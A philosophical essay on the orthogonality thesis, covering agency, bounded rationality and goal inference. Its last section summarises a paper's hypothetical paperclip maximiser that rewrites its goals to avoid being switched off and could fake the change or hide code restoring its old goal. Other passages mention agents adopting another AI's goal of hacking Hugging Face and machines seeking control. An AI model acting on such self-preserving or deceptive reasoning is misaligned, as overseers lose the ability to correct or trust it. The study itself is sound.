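Armstrong wanted an argument that covers designs without a separate utility function. He starts with AIXI, the ideal reward-maximiser, which works with any reward signal and so can be rewarded for achieving any measurable goal. AIXI is impossible to build, so Armstrong imagines asking an AIXI-like super-agent to design a machine that could exist in the real world and would accomplish the super-agent's goal there. If the super-agent could succeed, such a machine is possible.

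Armstrong then argues that anyone who denies the thesis must accept that there is some goal G that no efficient real-world algorithm could have. A designer with unlimited intelligence and resources would have to fail to build such an algorithm, and so would a human society that tried for a million years with every incentive to succeed. No reinforcement learning or evolutionary pressure could produce one. A human society with great resources and a strong motive to achieve G directly would also have to fail, since the society itself can be seen as an algorithm. Armstrong thinks this last claim goes against everything we know about human nature.

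The argument makes a persuasive case that almost any goal can be pursued effectively, but it less clearly establishes that an agent could represent almost any goal as its final goal. AIXI's objective is its reward signal, so on a functional view, an AIXI rewarded for making paperclips would want the reward and make paperclips to get it. The machine that the super-agent designs need not represent paperclips as its final goal either, if some other mechanism would produce more of them. A society that pursued G because somebody had threatened or paid it would have G only as a means. The planner does represent such a goal, because one can write "number of paperclips" directly into U, provided the planner's model of the world includes paperclips.

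Armstrong also suggests starting from human motives. If engineers could build an AI with the motives of any human who has ever lived, the possible goals would already range from those of religious saints to those of serial killers. They could then try to edit the goals directly, for example by taking an AI modelled on a charity worker obsessed with saving distant lives and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising paperclips". He calls this second step more speculative, and it is, because it assumes that the worker's devotion is a separable part whose object can be swapped. Her concern might instead be inseparable from her memories, her sympathy and her ideas about what a life is, none of which would make sense when applied to paperclips.

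### Whether means-ends reasoning already contains desire

A critic can object that Bostrom's definition of intelligence tacitly includes motivation. Intelligence, as he defines it, includes skill at means-ends reasoning, which has to start from an end. If having an end is having a desire, then every intelligent system already has desires. Bostrom's own definition would then connect intelligence and desire, while the thesis seems to separate them.

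The reply is that means-ends reasoning requires some end but no particular one. Everyone has a birthday, but not the same one. Similarly, every intelligent agent may have a final goal without all of them sharing the same one. Only the claim that they all share one would contradict the thesis. The planner cannot run its calculation without some U, but the calculation runs equally well whether U counts paperclips or happy people.

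A system may also have an end without having a desire. A phone's navigation program can work out the quickest way to any address, but nobody supposes that it wants to go to all of them. It takes an end as input and reasons from it hypothetically, as people do when they solve a puzzle about how a burglar might get into a bank. Skill at means-ends reasoning can therefore exist without any corresponding desire, just as Hume thought knowledge of causes could. A desire is present when the system acts on one of these ends.

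The objection does succeed against Bostrom's alien optimisation process, which is meant to pursue goals without having anything that clearly functions as a desire. If the process reasons from an end and acts on the result, that end functions as a desire, however strange its form.

A more ambitious critic might say that some particular ends do come with intelligence, such as wanting accurate beliefs, since an agent that never tried to find anything out would plan badly. But a paperclip maximiser could study metallurgy only to make more paperclips, and stop when further study no longer helped. Its pursuit of knowledge would then be an instrumental goal, which agents with different final goals can share. To rule out the paperclip goal itself, the critic would need a reason why an intelligent agent could not have it as a final goal. One such reason would be that some beliefs about value motivate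 by themselves and that no intelligent agent could avoid acquiring them.

Without such a reason, the thesis holds for planners whose models can express their goals. It is more informative than under the behavioural definitions, because it means that skill at planning does not determine what an agent plans for. But it covers fewer systems. It excludes the rock, the thermostat and a chess program that plays well purely by stored responses. It also excludes a factory controller that had learned billions of effective habits for making paperclips, although its owner would find it just as hard to stop as a planner if those habits included keeping people away from the switch.

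## Whether an agent's goals must be its own

An engineer can make R-Max, the planning program in the simulated maze, seek grain instead of cheese by changing one number. The program would run equally well with either number and would be no worse off if it never reached food again, whereas a hungry rat would suffer because it needs to eat. Some biologists and philosophers conclude that only the rat has a goal of its own, meaning one that matters to the system itself, and several of them hold that a system must have such a goal to be an agent. If they are right, functional accounts of desire attribute desires to too many systems, and the orthogonality thesis, as a claim about agents, covers far fewer systems than it seemed to.

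Biology does not settle whether an agent's goals must be its own, because it lacks a widely accepted account of what agency is or how it arises (John Templeton Foundation, 2023). The Foundation describes agency as the capacity to make goal-directed changes to oneself and one's environment, and says it appears to be a general feature of living things. Its example is a film from the late 1950s in which a human immune cell chases a zigzagging bacterium among red blood cells, catches it and eats it.

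### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde offer one of the most detailed biological definitions of agency. They argue that an agent must meet three conditions, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them. A clock's parts are physically connected, but someone interested in telling the time still has to decide which parts belong to the clock. A living cell needs no such person, because it continually rebuilds the membrane that encloses it. Barandiaran and colleagues add that if every agent needed an observer to mark it off, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This argument shows at most that some observers must be individuals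 in their own right, not that every agent must be.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment. It need not supply the energy, since a gliding bird uses the wind's. Nor can we always detect it in the course of events, since a diver and someone who has fallen off a cliff move through the air in much the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues instead look for changes in the conditions under which the system and its environment affect each other. If S is the state of the system, E the state of the environment and Q the set of conditions, then

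dS/dt = F(S, E; Q) and dE/dt = G(S, E; Q),

and during some interval the system also changes one of the conditions, p, by an amount that depends on S:

Δp = H(S).

The diver's leg muscles change the conditions from standing on rock to falling freely, and gravity then pulls the diver down. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeler often chooses which factors to treat as conditions and which as ordinary variables.

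Normativity means that the system regulates its interactions according to a norm that comes from its own organisation. A planet cannot fail to follow the laws of motion, but a bacterium can fail to find food, and the failure is bad for the bacterium whether or not anyone is watching. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| System | Marks itself off? | Active source? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
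|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if this benefits the cell | no |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Their full definition describes a system that would meet all three conditions. An agent is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down if isolated from the rest. The network must also adjust its interactions with the environment in ways that help sustain some of those processes. In a bacterium, for example, metabolism builds the membrane and the flagella, the membrane holds the metabolism together, and the flagella carry the bacterium to the sugar that feeds it.

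A thermostat does not meet this definition. Its sensor and switch do not produce each other, and either would last for years on its own. Whoever turned the dial chose the setting of 20 degrees, and the thermostat would last just as long in a room at 15. Even if heating the room protected its circuits from frost, its parts would still not produce or sustain one another. A candle flame comes closer, because its heat vaporises the wax that feeds it, and it can go out. But it does nothing different when the wax runs low, so it does not regulate its interaction with its surroundings.

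In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) describes goals as playing the role in agents that equilibria play elsewhere in nature. A ball settles at the bottom of a bowl and stays there, but a bacterium has to keep working to avoid equilibrium with its surroundings, because in that state it would be dead.

### Machines and imposed ends

Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system that only optimises a function fixed from outside is not a model of agency. This criterion excludes R-Max and, on most descriptions, the paperclip maximiser. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that agency is not computational at all, so only organisms are true agents.

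Their main argument is about relevance. An organism lives in what they call a large world, where useful cues are scarce and ambiguous, and it must work out what is relevant before it can reason about anything. What is relevant depends on what is good or bad for the organism, and its most basic good is staying alive. An algorithm operates in a small world of well-defined problems, and can solve only problems that its rules already contain, explicitly or implicitly. It also has nothing to lose, so it never has to work out what matters.

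AI agents now turn vague requests into definite tasks, for instance when a user complains only that a program feels slow. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that training built in this ability "implicitly". But they also describe a bacterium's swimming as an evolved automatism with very little flexibility, which natural selection built in over many generations. If a bacterium can be an agent with built-in responses, such responses cannot disqualify the machine, and the remaining difference is that the bacterium can die.

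Jaeger and colleagues also rely on a conjecture by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. Enzymes in a cell make the components of other enzymes, so everything in the cell that produces something is itself produced by something else in the cell. Rosen argued that no algorithm can completely capture a system organised in such loops, though one might approximate it. A reviewer of *Naturalizing relevance realization* objects on a personal blog that the argument assumes classical computation and leaves out unconventional ways of processing information. Even if Rosen was right, a limit on complete descriptions of cells does not show that an engineer could never build a physical machine organised like a cell, or that an ordinary program could not pursue a goal well.

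Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, bases the distinction on where goals come from. In Popa's example, software that monitors a user's mental health may learn to recognise a warning sign that no programmer listed, and decide to suggest a helpline. But any goal it sets itself is a sub-goal of one that people chose, such as helping users in distress. Popa extends this to artificial life. If scientists designed synthetic creatures to reproduce because breeding them cost less than building each generation, the research project's aims would explain why the offspring exist.

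Popa adopts the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues but lets people supply the norm, which the original account explicitly rules out. Popa can therefore attribute a kind of agency to the monitoring software, though not moral agency, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues would deny that it is an agent. Popa is mainly concerned with responsibility. When such software fails a patient, Popa wants investigators to examine the program's workings, the designers' goals, and perhaps the doctor's decision to recommend it.

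The sub-goal argument works well when people can say what the overall goal was. It works less well for cases such as the July 2026 incident, in which AI agents adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking Hugging Face. Those systems can be traced back to human projects, but that does not mean the hacking served the goals of the people who ran them. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, suggests that a language model is only one component of a collaborative agent, in which a human writes the prompts and checks the results. This description fits someone drafting a letter with a chatbot better than it fits a system that works unsupervised for a day.

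Aristotle drew a similar distinction between natural things and artefacts, which Fourie (2025) applies to AI in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*. An acorn has within itself the source of its growth into an oak. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, but nothing in wood tends towards being slept on. The bed has that end because a carpenter made it for sleeping and people use it that way. Fourie classes AI systems with the bed because designers, trainers and users impose ends on them, even on systems that modify themselves. Different people may impose conflicting ends.

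None of this shows that a machine cannot act. Wong points out in *Interrogating artificial agency* that if artificial agency is in some sense parasitic on human agency, artificial systems can still act. Wong also distinguishes two ways of investigating agency. A physiologist looks for the internal organisation that makes action possible, while a field biologist meeting an unknown species has to judge by its behaviour. Barandiaran and colleagues take the physiologist's approach, so their verdict on whether a machine is an agent need not change however purposefully it behaves.

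### Evolved values and the problem of relevance

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* takes the biological view and argues directly against the orthogonality thesis. According to the paper, natural selection has given organisms internal substitutes for itself. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry, which corrects the error before the poison kills the animal. Pain, hunger and fear work in similar ways, and no single utility function combines them. These mechanisms also direct an animal's attention to what affects its survival, and it ignores most of the rest. Knowledge and values therefore evolved together, which is why the paper calls the orthogonality thesis unrealistic.

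It then argues that an intelligent system could not do without such filters. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would face

30^60 ≈ 4 × 10^88

sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world is less tidy than chess. A paperclip maximiser that tried to list every possible obstacle would have to consider rust, termites, earthquakes, burrowing rodents and so on without end. A machine governed by one rigid goal would therefore be swamped. Language models avoid this because they have learned from human writing which next steps are plausible, and they absorbed human values along with human knowledge. Asked to design a paperclip factory, such a model would not propose human flesh as a raw material.

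Chess programs are a counterexample to part of this argument. They play for the single goal of winning, using shortcuts suited to that goal instead of examining 10^88 sequences. A paperclip maximiser could likewise use shortcuts suited to paperclips and, like the manager of a human factory, would not have to list every obstacle.

The argument does support a more limited conclusion. Intelligence requires some way of telling what is relevant, and a system that learns this from people will probably pick up much of what they care about. That makes some kinds of machine more likely than others, but it doesn't show that the others are impossible. The paper also holds that language models have only acquired values, not inherent ones, and that these values pervade everything the models produce. If so, a value can guide everything a system produces without being the system's own.

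### Origin, revision and survival

The case against counting machines as agents depends on the assumption that a goal assigned to a system is not its own. Yet people did not choose most of their goals independently. Evolution gave them a taste for sugar and a fear of heights, and parents and teachers supplied much of the rest. A woman whose parents made her practise the violin every day may come to love playing it, and that love is her own even if her parents planned it.

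Perhaps her case differs because her parents influenced someone who already had needs and wishes, whereas an engineer starts with something that has none. But then the new goal is hers because of her existing needs, not because of its origin. Suppose a laboratory assembled an exact copy of a natural bacterium. Like the original, it would swim towards sugar and starve without it. Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent by its present organisation, so they would have to count both as agents. For Popa, the aims of the research project would explain the copy's goals. That explanation could help establish who is responsible if the copy escapes and does damage, but it does not settle whether sugar matters to the copy.

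Another suggestion is that an agent's goal is its own if the agent can examine it and give it up. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, make this a condition of full autonomy, along with freedom from manipulation and oppression. They compare current AI systems to people formed by severely oppressive upbringings, because training imposes values that the systems cannot critically revise.

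The comparison suggests that imposed goals can still be real goals. Someone brought up to believe that her only purpose is to serve her husband may lack autonomy, but she does want to serve him, and anyone trying to predict what she will do should take that into account. Formosa and colleagues treat a bacterium as a clear case of basic agency, although it cannot examine its goals. They deny even basic agency to current AI systems, partly because these systems work within objectives fixed in advance, but a bacterium's objectives are also fixed in advance. The ability to revise goals may distinguish autonomous agents from simpler ones, but it cannot distinguish a bacterium from a thermostat, since neither has it.

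Jaeger and colleagues hold that motivation ultimately comes from fragility and mortality, since a system that cannot die or be damaged has no reason to act. This explains why food matters to a bacterium, but many goals have little to do with the survival of whoever has them. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal. The survival of its relatives can explain the bee's behaviour, but that explanation is less convincing for a person who dies for a political cause.

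Barandiaran and colleagues are more flexible, allowing for self-maintaining networks at levels other than the body, including habits and social identities. Smoking, for example, brings on the craving that leads to more smoking, so the habit sustains itself even while it damages the smoker's lungs. A political cause may also be someone's own goal because pursuing it maintains the way of life that makes her who she is.

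This fits human beings better, but it also makes the test easier for machines to pass. An AI agent might work in short sessions and begin each one by reading notes from the last. The notes keep the project going, and each session produces the notes for the next. If the agent also found ways round obstacles that threatened to end the project, it would somewhat resemble a self-sustaining habit. A critic could reply that a file of notes, unlike an enzyme, stays intact on a disk with no help from the process that wrote it. The definition does not settle whether that difference is enough to exclude the agent.

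### Machines that maintain themselves

A machine can maintain itself without having a stake in anything. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery is low, but if it does not get there, it can sit without power for months and work again once someone charges it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that a robot's body is mostly hard, inert material, so it lacks the vulnerability of an organism, which must keep matter and energy flowing through it. The paper adds that an AI system in a data centre does not secure its own electricity, because the centre's staff and equipment do that.

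A more demanding case is a colony of robots on a remote island. Their parts wear out within weeks, so the robots make replacements for one another, and also make the tools this requires. They search for ore and move their solar panels when the weather changes. If they stop, the colony decays beyond repair. People designed the first robots, but the colony now appears to meet all three conditions for agency. Barandiaran and colleagues state that an agent need not be alive. Jaeger and colleagues would have to count the colony as an organism or show that no artefact could be organised in this way. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* does not rule out self-producing machines, though it holds that nobody is yet ready to build one as complex and sensitive as an organism.

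Suppose the designers also programmed the colony to make as many paperclips as it can while keeping itself in repair. If the paperclips only pile up on the beach, making them does nothing to maintain the colony, so no norm of the colony's own governs that activity. If the robots instead use some of the paperclips to hold their solar panels in place, making that many does help to maintain the colony. Yet the robots might make the same number of paperclips by the same methods in both cases, so whether a goal is a system's own, in this sense, need not affect how the system pursues it.

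The phrase "intrinsic motivation" can hide what is at issue here. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* uses it for an inner drive such as self-preservation, which the paper denies that language models have. In machine learning, the phrase usually refers to rewards that a program calculates for itself, often to encourage exploration. A common version adds a curiosity bonus to the reward for the task:

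total reward = task reward + β × (observation − prediction)²,

where β sets how much the bonus counts. Suppose a robot is looking for a key in an empty building and earns nothing from the task until it finds one. It predicts that a room's brightness will be 0.2, and measures 0.8. The squared error is 0.36, so the robot earns a bonus for going in. On its next visit it predicts 0.7, and the error falls to 0.01, so it does better to look elsewhere.

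This reward is intrinsic only in that it depends on the robot's own predictions. The designers chose the formula and the value of β, and a robot that has nothing left to discover is in no danger. Curiosity rewards therefore do not show that machines have goals of their own in the biological sense. But a machine without a survival drive may still do things that its task does not directly reward.

### The thesis under biological definitions

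If only self-maintaining beings are agents, then present machines are not agents, and the orthogonality thesis, which is a claim about possible agents, does not apply to them. It applies to organisms and might apply to the island colony, but how far it holds for them depends on what self-maintenance requires.

Jaeger and colleagues call staying alive the primary and principal goal of all living beings. If that means every agent pursues only its own survival, the orthogonality thesis is false, because all agents share one final goal and differ only in their means. But it is hard to believe that people who knowingly die for others care only about their own survival. A more plausible reading is that an agent can have other final goals as long as pursuing them does not destroy it too soon. The thesis then holds with a restriction, because an organism that wants above all to stop existing may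 not stay an organism for long. This restriction is much like Bostrom's exception for minds that want to be stupid. It is tighter if each goal must help maintain the agent. The colony could then have making paperclips as a goal of its own only if it needed paperclips to maintain itself, and even then it might make them only for that purpose and not for their own sake.

This leaves open what a capable machine would do if it were not an agent. Fourie explains instrumental goals using Aristotle's notion of hypothetical necessity. Bricks and beams, for example, are necessary only if there is to be a house. The same holds whether the end comes from a thing's nature or from a designer. If engineers give a machine a long-term task in a place where resources are limited, it may need to acquire resources to complete the task, even though nobody listed that as a goal and the machine has nothing at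 stake.

A chess engine takes its opponent's pieces without any desire to dominate. Similarly, a machine could seek control because doing so helps it achieve an assigned goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* suggests that machines will not seek control because they did not evolve to compete, but the lack of an evolved drive removes only one reason for seeking it. To rule out seeking control for an assigned goal, the paper has to rely on its separate claim that the human values a language model has absorbed would filter out harmful steps.

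Hypothetical necessity concerns what a task requires, but a particular machine may fail to discover the requirement or may have been built not to act on it. The requirements also depend on the task. A warehouse system told to keep the shelves full for twenty years might have a great deal of use for a second power supply, which would be of little use to a system told to fill today's orders. Fourie therefore suggests shortening the period over which AI systems plan.

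The claim that people impose all of a machine's goals even gives some support to a reworded thesis, that almost any level of competence could be combined with almost any assigned end. Fourie observes that an artefact has no inner nature confining it to the function its makers intended, whereas a horse cannot become a cow. If the same is true of AI systems, that is a reason to accept the reworded thesis. Denying that such a machine is an agent would not make a badly chosen end any safer, though it may change who is to blame for what the machine does, and perhaps whether anyone can wrong it by switching it off.

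## Bounded agents: goals under limited computation and self-knowledge

R-Max can compare every route through its small maze, but no agent can compare every possible plan in the real world, because every real agent has limited computation, memory, time and information. An agent with these limits, called a bounded agent, will sometimes fail to do what best serves its goal. Its mistakes make the goal harder to identify, and its limits may rule out some combinations of intelligence and goal.

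### Settling for good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Herbert Simon (1955) argued that economists assume too much about people. Their "economic man" knows his situation well, has stable preferences, and can calculate which option ranks highest. Simon knew of no evidence that people perform such calculations when a choice is at all complex, though he allowed that the unconscious might be better at it. He suggested treating limits on computing power, like limits on running speed, as constraints within which a person chooses. According to Competition Policy International, the term "bounded rationality" first appeared in *Models of Man* (1957), a collection of Simon's papers.

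Simon's main simplification was the aspiration level, the boundary between outcomes a person finds satisfactory and those they do not. Someone selling a house might decide to accept any offer of $15,000 or more. The seller then needs only two values, 1 for a satisfactory price and 0 for anything less, and can stop looking once an offer is good enough. This is known as satisficing, and it can save a great deal of work. In the middle of a chess game, the next eight moves by each player can go in about 10^24 ways. Simon tried looking only for moves that led to clearly won positions, and in the two games he examined he had to consider fewer than 100 lines of play.

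An obvious objection is that $25,000 is better than $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon replied that offers often come one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He also suggested that the two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, might only approximate a finer scale. But a seller who cares only whether an offer is satisfactory differs from one who wants as much money as possible and uses $15,000 as a shortcut. Given both offers at once, the first seller might take either, while the second would take $25,000. If the $16,000 offer comes first and alone, both sellers accept it, so an observer couldn't tell whether the seller wanted only a satisfactory price or was using a shortcut to try to get the most money.

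### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) asked what the best design for a limited machine would be. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long and lose on time. A designer could tell the program to work out the best use of its thinking time before each move, but that calculation also takes time. Russell and Subramanian concluded that designers should look for the best program, since designers control the program.

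Let M be a machine, L_M the set of programs it can run, and **E** a set of environments it might face, each with probability p(E). Let U be a utility function that scores the whole history of an environment. The value of a program l is then

V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) · U(the history that l produces on M in E),

and an agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**),

meaning the program in L_M with the highest value. Such a program always exists if the machine can run only finitely many. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. Some of them play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected results under tournament rules.

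Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that sorts letters by address and jams if the next letter arrives before it has finished with the last. Suppose it has three ways to read an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have average scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If a letter arrives every 6 seconds, the best program uses the five-second method. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, the five-second method has a 50% chance of finishing in time, so its expected score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The seven-second method reads addresses better but has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its expected score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

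The winning program might consist of a single instruction to run the five-second method. It doesn't need to contain anything that scores sorted letters or compares them with jams. Russell and Subramanian say that the utility function is "external to the agent" and defines the designer's problem. A design may represent the function explicitly, but it doesn't have to.

Bounded optimality therefore supports only a behavioural version of the orthogonality thesis. For any utility function U, some program performs best by the standard of U on a given machine, but that program may still do badly and may have no internal motivational state. We also can't always infer U from the program, because the same program might be best both for sorting letters accurately and for avoiding complaints from the public.

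*From Grind to Grasp* (2026), an account of bounded agents, counts reading observations, choosing computations and updating beliefs as part of an agent's work. Its utility function expresses how well events meet the agent's goal, and the paper allows that a policy may pursue this goal imperfectly, as surely happens with real agents. But an observer who sees only an imperfect policy has to work out which of its features reflect the goal and which are mistakes.

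### Why mistakes hide goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone can never determine what an irrational agent wants. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, biases and errors. A pair (p, R) fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

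Suppose a woman takes cake when she can have cake or fruit, and fruit when she can have fruit or bread. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for cake, fruit, bread | Cake or fruit? | Fruit or bread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 2, 1, 0 | cake | fruit |
| Perverse: takes the option with the lowest reward | −2, −1, 0 | cake | fruit |
| Indifferent: follows a fixed list of choices, whatever the reward | 0, 0, 0 | cake | fruit |

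The perverse row works for any agent. Each planner p has an opposite, −p, that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative, which means (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. With the indifferent planner, any reward function can fit any behaviour.

Further experiments would not help. If we knew that the woman was rational, we could learn more about her tastes by offering her new combinations of food. But Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, and a pair that fits her complete policy fits every possible test.

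Choosing the simplest pair probably would not identify the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair. Once we have the woman's policy, a few short instructions turn it into an indifferent planner with a constant reward, so the odd pairs are about as short as any pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a pair people would find reasonable is longer, because it has to describe her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it varies.

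A critic can object that the same reasoning would undermine physics. A physicist could write the entire history of the universe into the "laws" and leave the initial conditions blank, but this is hardly a reason to stop using simplicity to find laws. The shortest way to generate the woman's behaviour may be to start from her actual tastes and habits of thought, in which case the indifferent planner would have to contain that calculation and a little more. This is a good objection to the conjecture. But the perverse pair would still be only slightly longer than the true one, and in some programming languages it might be shorter, so the difference in length is a weak basis for deciding whether someone loves or hates cake.

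We could instead exclude perverse planners by definition, arguing that if an agent always minimises a quantity, it wants less of it, so the quantity can't be its reward. This is plausible on a functional account of desire. But if we applied the same rule to every persistent failure, we would have to say that someone who plans to save money and never manages it really wants to be poor. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar complaint about economists who infer preferences directly from choices.

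In practice, people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about likely goals and reasonable planning that cannot come from observation alone. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes ascribing preferences from taking Dennett's intentional stance. People take the intentional stance to predict what someone will do, but they ascribe preferences to find out what would satisfy that person. The three rows of the table lead to the same predictions, but a host who wanted to please the woman would serve cake if the first row were true, would serve bread if the second were, and could serve anything if the third were.

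### Looking at how the agent thinks

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a case where a single action fits two opposite goals, but the agent's program would show which one she has. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls rather than folds. She may be trying to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and hoping to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, in which case she wants to lose the hand.

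Alice could be running either of two programs. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call, since the cards favour Alice and Bob's manner suggests that he will win, but anyone who could read the code would know which one she was running.

The limits of bounded agents support defining agency by how a system thinks as well as by what it does. A bounded system can be trying to achieve something without taking the best action, so we may have to examine the structure of its reasoning to know what it is trying to do. The intentional stance works well on people partly because we already know roughly what people want. We have much less of this background knowledge about a neural network with a trillion parameters.

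But there are other ways to justify assumptions about a planner. We could give an agent tasks that are too easy to get wrong, and assume that its mistakes become rarer as tasks become easier. We could watch Alice play when she knows what Bob is holding. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a method that starts by assuming that people choose well apart from random errors, then adjusts its model of their planning to fit their systematic mistakes. They are less hopeful about explaining biases as the best use of limited computation in the environment where humans evolved, because this would be extremely difficult and assumes that people's goals are much the same as evolution's.

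Inspection also depends on assumptions. Alice's code reveals her goal only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that chance, and a neural network has no such labels. Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore does not require a cognitive definition of agency. But it shows that anyone who defines goals by behaviour needs further assumptions to separate a bounded agent's goal from its competence, and the orthogonality thesis is meaningless without that separation.

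### Goals that do not fit in the machine

If every way of scoring outcomes counts as a goal, computational limits rule out most goals. Suppose we describe outcomes by 27 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a certain lamp is on. These facts have 2^27 possible combinations, or about 134 million. A goal that labels each combination good or bad, with no pattern, takes 2^27 bits to write down, or 16 megabytes, so the eight-megabyte chess computer cannot store it. Even if its memory held nothing but a goal, the computer could represent at most one in every 2^(2^26) of the possible ways to label the combinations.

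An agent with limited storage cannot represent every possible goal, so the claim that it could have "any final goal" is strictly false. But almost all the goals this excludes are patternless lists, which nobody could state or would want a machine to have. The limit has little effect on the examples that people argue about. A goal of making paperclips, for instance, takes only a few words to state, given a way to recognise paperclips.

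Some goals are short to state but hard to evaluate. A machine that wanted to minimise the total distance that all the world's aircraft will fly over the next century could not calculate that distance exactly for any plan, so it would have to rely on rough estimates. A machine that wanted something else would have the same trouble if somebody paid it to solve the problem. The difficulty comes from the task, so it does not count against the thesis, even in Arbital's strong form. Armstrong's exclusion covers a different problem, in which an agent needs too long just to find out what its goal is.

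Armstrong also suggests a way to give a limited agent a chosen goal. Suppose somebody could build an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A system no more intelligent than a person could ask it what would follow from each option and pick whichever best served some goal G. The two together would be a superintelligent agent with goal G, even though the part with the goal only has to compare the oracle's predictions. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is compatible with only a few goals must therefore explain why nobody could build or use such an oracle.

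Memory limits may also give an agent a reason to discard part of its goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical machine whose goal is X if a certain mathematical conjecture is false and Y if it is true. Once the machine proves the conjecture, it no longer needs the part about X, and deleting that part would free some memory. If the proof is correct, the deletion won't change what the machine does. If the machine is slightly unsure of its proof, it has to weigh the freed memory against the chance of pursuing the wrong goal.

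### Changing a goal to win trust

Miller and colleagues' main argument concerns a larger change. They begin with a paperclip maximiser that is less intelligent than a human and improves itself to make more paperclips. Once it reaches human level, it realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after their interests, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe, and the programmers would know this. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and what the programmers want.

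The machine uses its original goal, making paperclips, to decide whether to adopt a new one. Suppose that with the original goal it has a 10 per cent chance of survival and would make a million paperclips if it survived, so it can expect to make 100,000. With the new goal, it has a 90 per cent chance of survival but would make only half a million, so it can expect to make 450,000. It should therefore adopt the new goal, even though it would then no longer care only about paperclips.

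Later in the story, the machine also adds human flourishing to its goal so that other people will have less to fear from it, and makes its code easier to read so that they can check. It gives itself a very strong aversion to giving in to blackmail. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

A simple game shows why a promise would not be enough. Alice can be nice or mean to the machine, which then decides whether to reward her. Suppose the machine gains 10 units of utility if she is nice and loses 4 if it rewards her. It would gladly accept both together, but once Alice has been nice, it does better by withholding the reward. Alice foresees this and is mean. If the machine visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise lowers its utility by 5, it will prefer to reward her. Alice can now trust it, and by its old utility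 function the machine ends up with 6 instead of nothing.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that would account for most such changes to a machine's utility function. The machine must expect the change to serve its old utility function, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to at least partly observe its utility function. The last condition is easier to meet because the machine is a physical thing whose code others might inspect. But the machine would do even better if it could fake the change, or hide a program that later restored the old goal. Others would suspect this, so a real change would be less valuable.

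The new goals need not be kinder. A machine that wants more paperclips and expects to meet enemies might make itself hate green ones, so that its enemies would produce them to hurt it and thereby increase the total. Complete honesty is not always an advantage either. If a machine that defends a castle can never lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so attackers will infer from its silence that the castle is weak.

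According to Miller and colleagues, how much a machine changes its goal depends on its environment. A machine far more powerful than everyone else has no need to please anyone, so the orthogonality thesis applies to it in full. A machine with a few powerful neighbours will probably change its goal somewhat, and how it does so will depend on its understanding of game theory, and therefore on its intelligence. If many equally advanced machines compete for scarce resources, and those that fall slightly behind die, each may have to devote nearly its whole utility function to influencing the others, and they might all end up with almost the same goal. Miller and colleagues add that a mixture of aggressive and passive machines might persist instead, and that a former paperclip maximiser would probably always keep a little concern for paperclips.

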